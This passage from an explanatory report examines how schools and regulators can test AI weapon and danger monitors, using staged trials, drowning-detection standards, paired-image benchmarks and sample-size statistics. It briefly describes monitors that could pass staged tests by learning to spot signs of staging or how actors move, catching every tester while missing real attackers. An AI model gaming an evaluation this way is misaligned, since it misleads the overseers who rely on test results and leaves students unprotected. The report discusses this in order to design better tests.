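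In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a reason for caution when they replaced the model's own description of an image with a very different one. The model's confidence barely changed in about 40 percent of cases, and in 82 to 90 percent of cases for the version that Xiao and colleagues had retrained. The models could still see the image, so ignoring the swapped description may sometimes have been sensible.

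A more serious flaw is that the models' confidence showed no consistent drop after they wrote "wait" or "let me recheck." One model repeatedly corrected itself, then rated its confidence in a wrong answer 9 out of 10. A model can reach a low expected calibration error (ECE) by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without judging the individual case, much like the monitor that gives every alert the same 5.5 percent probability.

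An operator should treat a monitor's stated confidence as a raw score and recalibrate it against outcomes from the operator's own cameras. Repeating a question can also reveal uncertainty. When Junca and Junca sent Gemini the same request twice, 41 of 1,001 answers changed, almost all of them about falls. Counting a fall when either answer reported one raised the share of staged falls caught from 67 to 72 percent and added no false alarms on the main set of harmless laboratory clips.

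The wording of the request matters more. The original instructions included the rule that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Removing that rule raised the share of falls caught from 69 to 83 percent among people whose recordings were not used to develop the instructions. Junca and Junca recommend asking the model only for observations, such as where the person ended up, and leaving the decision rule to ordinary software. That would also make the answers easier to calibrate, because a school could change its rule without changing what the model reports.

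Models could also ask for missing context, but they rarely do. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain that training favors answering over asking. They trained models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous requests, and the answers became more accurate once users replied. Similarly, the rewriting instructions in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) require the rewriter to mark where an important detail is missing instead of guessing.

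These questions are about what a user meant, but a monitor needs to know what is happening in a building. More context doesn't always help with that, since many models got worse at recognizing tests when told they were being tested. A specific question to someone who knows the answer, such as "Are any students dressed as soldiers today?", seems more promising. The monitor should send the question with the alert rather than delay the alert until someone replies.

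## Testing whether a monitor can tell staged from real

A school can't test a monitor with a real attack, so nearly every safe test is staged. For example, a staff member might walk down a corridor with a replica rifle. Suppose the monitor detects the staff member's badge and a colleague with a clipboard, and estimates a 0.05 percent chance of an attack. That is a good estimate, because nobody is in danger, but the tester will record a miss.

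The vendor could fix this "miss" by training the monitor to ignore badges, clipboards and other signs of staging. The monitor would then pass the test but raise an alert about every student with a prop. A monitor can also pass by learning how people move when they pretend to attack, much as some fall detectors learned how volunteers drop onto mats. It might then catch every tester but miss a real attacker.

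Testers can avoid part of this problem by separately scoring the monitor's answers to "Is someone carrying a rifle-shaped object?" and "Is anyone in danger?" The first question has the same correct answer whether the person is a tester or an attacker, so a staged test can score it fairly. The correct answer to the second depends on which of them it is, so a staged test shows only how the monitor answers it for harmless scenes.

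Mokhtari and colleagues told their annotators to judge every clip as if it were real footage, even when it plainly came from a film, and gave the models a similar instruction. This makes the scoring fair, but it only measures whether the models can recognize scenes that would be dangerous if they were real. A school also needs to know whether the scene is real.

### Pretending to drown

ISO 20380, an international standard, sets formal tests for camera systems that look for drowning swimmers in pools. It avoids the problem of staging by defining a detection as the recognition of a "stationary solid mass such as a person or object" that stays on the bottom of the pool (ISO, 2017). A manikin fits that definition as well as a swimmer does, so an alarm about a sunken manikin is correct.

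To pass, a system must detect at least 80 percent of the test cases and raise the alarm within 15 seconds. It may average no more than five false alarms a day in each pool, not counting alarms during activities such as aqua-aerobics or the use of play structures. The test for harmless behavior is easy because a swimmer simply stands still in shallow water for 35 to 40 seconds. The supplier carries out the tests.

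Staff can switch off detection in part of the pool for a rescue drill. They set a time limit, and the screen shows the affected zone until detection automatically resumes. This is safer at a pool than at a school because lifeguards are already watching the water.

A draft companion standard, ISO (2026), covers earlier signs of drowning, and its tests do involve acting. A trained rescuer imitates a struggling swimmer by going under at least three times in 45 seconds, for a total of 20 seconds, while staying within two meters. The system has to detect at least 80 percent of all the tests and 60 percent for each of three behaviors. A monitor that raised no alarm because it recognized the rescuer was acting would fail.

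One of the three behaviors is staying underwater for 30 seconds without struggling, which children also do for fun. A system that passes may therefore raise alerts about breath-holding games. The draft allows up to 15 false notifications a day in each pool. That is probably tolerable because a lifeguard can check on a swimmer within seconds, but a school could not tolerate the same rate if each false alert brought armed police.

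### Real footage and silent trials

Recordings of real attacks avoid the problem of acting, but they are few and mostly show attacks that happened in view of a camera. A monitor could do well on all of them and still miss a gun that stays hidden until the last moment, as may have happened at Antioch High School. Famous footage may also have been in a vision-language model's training data. Testers should look for unpublished recordings they can use with the consent of the police and the victims' families, and mix in ordinary footage from the same cameras. They also have to find out what an operator would have known that day, such as whether the school had planned a drill.

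A silent trial tests the monitor in the building where it will work. The monitor runs on the live cameras for several months, but its alerts go into a log and don't trigger a response. Reviewers judge the same scenes without seeing its answers. The trial should last long enough to include a costume day, a school play and a drill.

Mokhtari and colleagues offer a good model for the reviewers' part of the trial. Their annotators answered "Yes," "No" or "Unsure" and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Nobody compared the answers with the labels until the annotators had finished. One annotator judged 20 clips twice without being told which were repeats and gave the same answer both times for each clip, though the annotator recognized at least three of them. A school's reviewers should also watch random footage that the monitor ignored, because otherwise the trial can't show what the monitor missed.

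Even in a silent trial, alerts above a set probability should go straight to a person who can call for help. It would be indefensible to record a real gun in the log and have nobody look at it for days. The trial loses little, even though the reviewers' answers on those scenes are no longer independent of the monitor.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania ran a trial roughly like this, with sensors that use Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed guns. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) describes the plan, in which the maker, CurvePoint, installed sensors at five doorways that December and expected 15 districts to join the pilot. In CurvePoint's laboratory tests, the system had identified concealed weapons with 95 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 4 percent.

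The laboratory figures were already reason to expect frequent false alerts. A superintendent in another pilot district told Reese that about 1,000 students enter a high school within 20 to 25 minutes. At a false-alert rate of 4 percent, 40 students would trigger one every morning, or nearly two a minute.

The system did worse in practice. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school had switched it off by November 2026. It had mistaken binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said of the hoped-for accuracy, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that the school had been a testing site, not an operational deployment.

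Smith's answer is fair, and the trial served its purpose, since the school found the problem before relying on the sensors and will get its money back. But Holtzman gave no exact figure, and other districts would learn more from counts of false alerts and missed test guns.

### Changing one fact at a time

Testers can also show a monitor two scenes that differ in a single fact and see whether its answer changes. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,510 such pairs. The researchers started with images that broke a written safety policy and used an image-editing model to remove only the offending feature, such as a weapon. An automatic check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23 percent of the rest by eye.

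Although every model tested received the policy, none classified more than 76 percent of the images correctly. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but the scoring method is still useful. For each pair, a model can classify both images correctly, call both safe, call both unsafe, or get both wrong. Calling both safe was by far the most common error. A monitor that called everything safe would classify half the images correctly without getting any pair right.

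*Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) reports the opposite tendency. The researchers matched 100 synthetic images of emergencies with harmless look-alikes. Real photographs are hard to match, and they found only 25 real pairs. The 17 models they tested tended to overreact to the look-alikes. The direction of the error evidently depends on the scenes and the question, so a school can't assume that its own monitor will err in the same direction as the models in a published benchmark.

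Some tests use much more closely matched pairs. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses 60 pairs of synthetic images that are identical in every pixel outside the changed area, so a model can't rely on differences in lighting or background. *EviSafe* (2026) removes the dangerous evidence and checks whether the verdict changes, which separates models that never detected the danger from models that keep flagging it after it is gone.

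A monitor can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) point out that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't show whether a model has recognized a hazard or merely noticed something odd. A test for schools should therefore include scenes that are odd but plainly harmless, such as a student in an inflatable dinosaur costume.

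SafetyPairs removes the weapon from the picture. Testing whether a monitor can handle staged conduct requires keeping the weapon in the picture and changing the fact that explains why it is there. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) comes closer, with 10,115 pairs in which the user's words stay the same but the picture changes, which changes the correct safety label.

### A test set for one school

The simplest strict pair uses the same clip twice and changes only the accompanying note. If the monitor can't read notes, the school can test the monitor together with whatever correction the operator makes for the day.

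Suppose that 25 people each carry a rifle-shaped object down a corridor, and that each also lies still on the floor. Another 25 people each write a message threatening a named classmate. Every clip and message goes to the monitor four times:

- without a note
- with a note that it is costume day
- with a verified drill notice that lists an officer with a training rifle, a volunteer lying on the floor, and the exact message
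- with a note that students are holding a die-in in that corridor and carrying a cardboard rifle

The table shows how the probability of real danger should change. The numbers are invented, but those for the rifle on ordinary and costume days match the corridor example.

| Clip or message | No note | Costume day | Drill | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle-shaped object | 1 in 1,000 | Falls to 1 in 10,000 | Falls to 1 in 20,000 | Falls to 1 in 5,000 |
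| Person lying still | 1 in 5 | No change | Falls to 1 in 500 | Falls to 1 in 2,000 |
| Threat to a named classmate | 1 in 70 | No change | Falls to 1 in 1,000 | No change |

The cells with no change matter as much as the others. A costume day explains a rifle but not a student lying on the floor, so a monitor that treats everything as less alarming on costume days will fail those cells. The tester should also add notes that ought to have no effect on the rifle clips, such as a drill notice for another wing, one that expired yesterday, or one that nobody has verified.

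Some of the rifle clips should also show people fleeing. For those clips, the probability should be 7.4 percent without a note and 0.8 percent with a note saying it is a costume day. A monitor whose estimate falls well below 0.8 percent with the note is giving the note too much weight.

Because everyone in the clips is acting, the clips' outcomes can't confirm the expected numbers. The school should agree on a range for each cell with its safety staff and the local police before running the test. Otherwise, people may be tempted to adjust the ranges to fit the results.

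Scoring the change in a monitor's estimate separately from its level helps to find the fault. If the monitor gives the rifle a 2 percent chance without a note and 0.2 percent with a note that it is costume day, it adjusts correctly for the note but overstates the danger about twentyfold, which recalibration can fix. If it gives 0.1 percent both times, it is right on ordinary days but doesn't adjust for the note, and recalibration won't fix that.

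The acted clips can't support every number that a school needs.

| Measure to report | What can support it |
|---|---|
| Share of rifle-shaped objects and people on the ground detected | Staged clips |
| Share of pairs with the right change in probability | The same clips with different notes |
| False alarms per camera per day | Continuous ordinary footage, including costume days and drills |
| Calibration near the school's thresholds | Logged alerts with known outcomes |
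| Share of cases deferred, and the time until a person decides | A silent trial |
| Share of real dangers missed | Recordings of real events |

The school should break down each of these by group, including skin color, age, sex and disability, since a detector could mistake a crutch for a rifle. For messages, the breakdown should include dialect and first language. After the Kenwood incident, for example, testers could have asked different people to hold the same bag of chips in the same light.

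The draft pool standard recommends considering gender, age and ethnicity when choosing people to act as casualties, but its pass marks apply only to behaviors. Suppose a quarter of the actors have dark skin, and a system detects the casualty in 50 percent of their tests and 90 percent of everyone else's. Its overall score would be 80 percent, so it could pass.

### How many trials a rare event needs

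A monitor that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works well when p is small. With no misses in 300 trials, a vendor can claim only that the miss rate is below 1 percent. One miss in 300 trials raises that limit to about 1.6 percent. To claim a miss rate below 0.1 percent, the vendor needs 3,000 trials without a miss.

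The trials have to be independent. In the test set above, the monitor judges 25 rifle clips four times each, but these count as only 25 trials, not 100, for estimating misses. Even if the monitor detects the rifle in every clip, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 12 percent. The set is large enough to show whether the monitor uses context, but far too small to show that it rarely misses a rifle. Breaking results down by group also raises the limit, because 300 trials divided among six groups leave 50 each, which gives an upper limit of 6 percent per group.

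A vendor whose monitor caught all 30 real attacks in its recordings could claim only that the monitor misses fewer than about 10 percent of real attacks. Thousands of staged trials would not improve that figure.

False alarms are much easier to measure, since every ordinary hour of footage is a trial. But even if ten cameras run for 30 days without a false alarm, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 1 percent per camera per day. Across Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras, that would allow about 70 false alarms a day.

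New York City's 2024 trial of Evolv weapons scanners in the subway shows how a large sample can mislead. According to EFF, a digital rights group critical of the technology, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and turned up 12 knives and no guns. That is enough scans to give a good measurement of the false-positive rate, about 4.3 percent. But the results don't show how often the scanners miss guns, because the sample size for that is the number of guns people carried through, which may have been zero.

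### What sellers claim and what states propose

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv, whose scanners were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent.

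A buyer therefore needs both error rates measured at the same setting. Otherwise, a vendor could truthfully quote the miss rate from the sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from the less sensitive one.

The proposed settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or any test results, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the scanners. It also let some schools cancel their contracts. According to Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, and only five of the 65 districts that could cancel asked to. The others may have been satisfied, or they may have had nothing to replace the scanners with.

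Lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island have proposed making weapons detection compulsory in schools. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023* (2026) would have required it at the main entrances of public schools from July 2027. Ordinary metal detectors would have qualified, but Blad reports that most of the debate was about AI systems. The bill died on April 2, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1023* (2026). After a shooting at Warner Robins High School that August, families affected by the 2024 shooting at Apalachee High School again called for a requirement, as WSB-TV's *Apalachee families share message of support, call to action* (2026) reports.

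The families have a reasonable case. Detectors sometimes find real guns, and Blad mentions a detector that identified a loaded handgun in a Nashville student's backpack in March 2026. A detector can miss some weapons and still be worth having. But the Georgia bill required only that the technology be "designed to detect" weapons, with no limit on misses or false alarms and no independent test, so a system as unreliable as the one at Hempfield could have met the definition.

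Insurance Journal's *Georgia Could Become First State With Weapons Detection in All Public Schools* (2026) reports that even supporters of detectors say alarm fatigue can affect the people who search bags. A useful test would therefore be to tell police in advance, carry a disabled gun through the entrance in a bag on a busy morning, and record whether anyone finds the gun.

Independent tests have so far only partly covered staged conduct. France's official evaluation recorded that the software in Cannes detected a fake gun from a fairground stall, but the gun was there by chance. Benschop and colleagues came closer to what schools need by comparing violence with harmless look-alikes in synthetic videos, but they tested general-purpose models rather than a product on a school's cameras. Neither pool standard includes a test with people at play. A state that wants to require detectors could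 pay an independent laboratory to test them with replicas, costumes and a declared drill, and publish the number of trials with the results.
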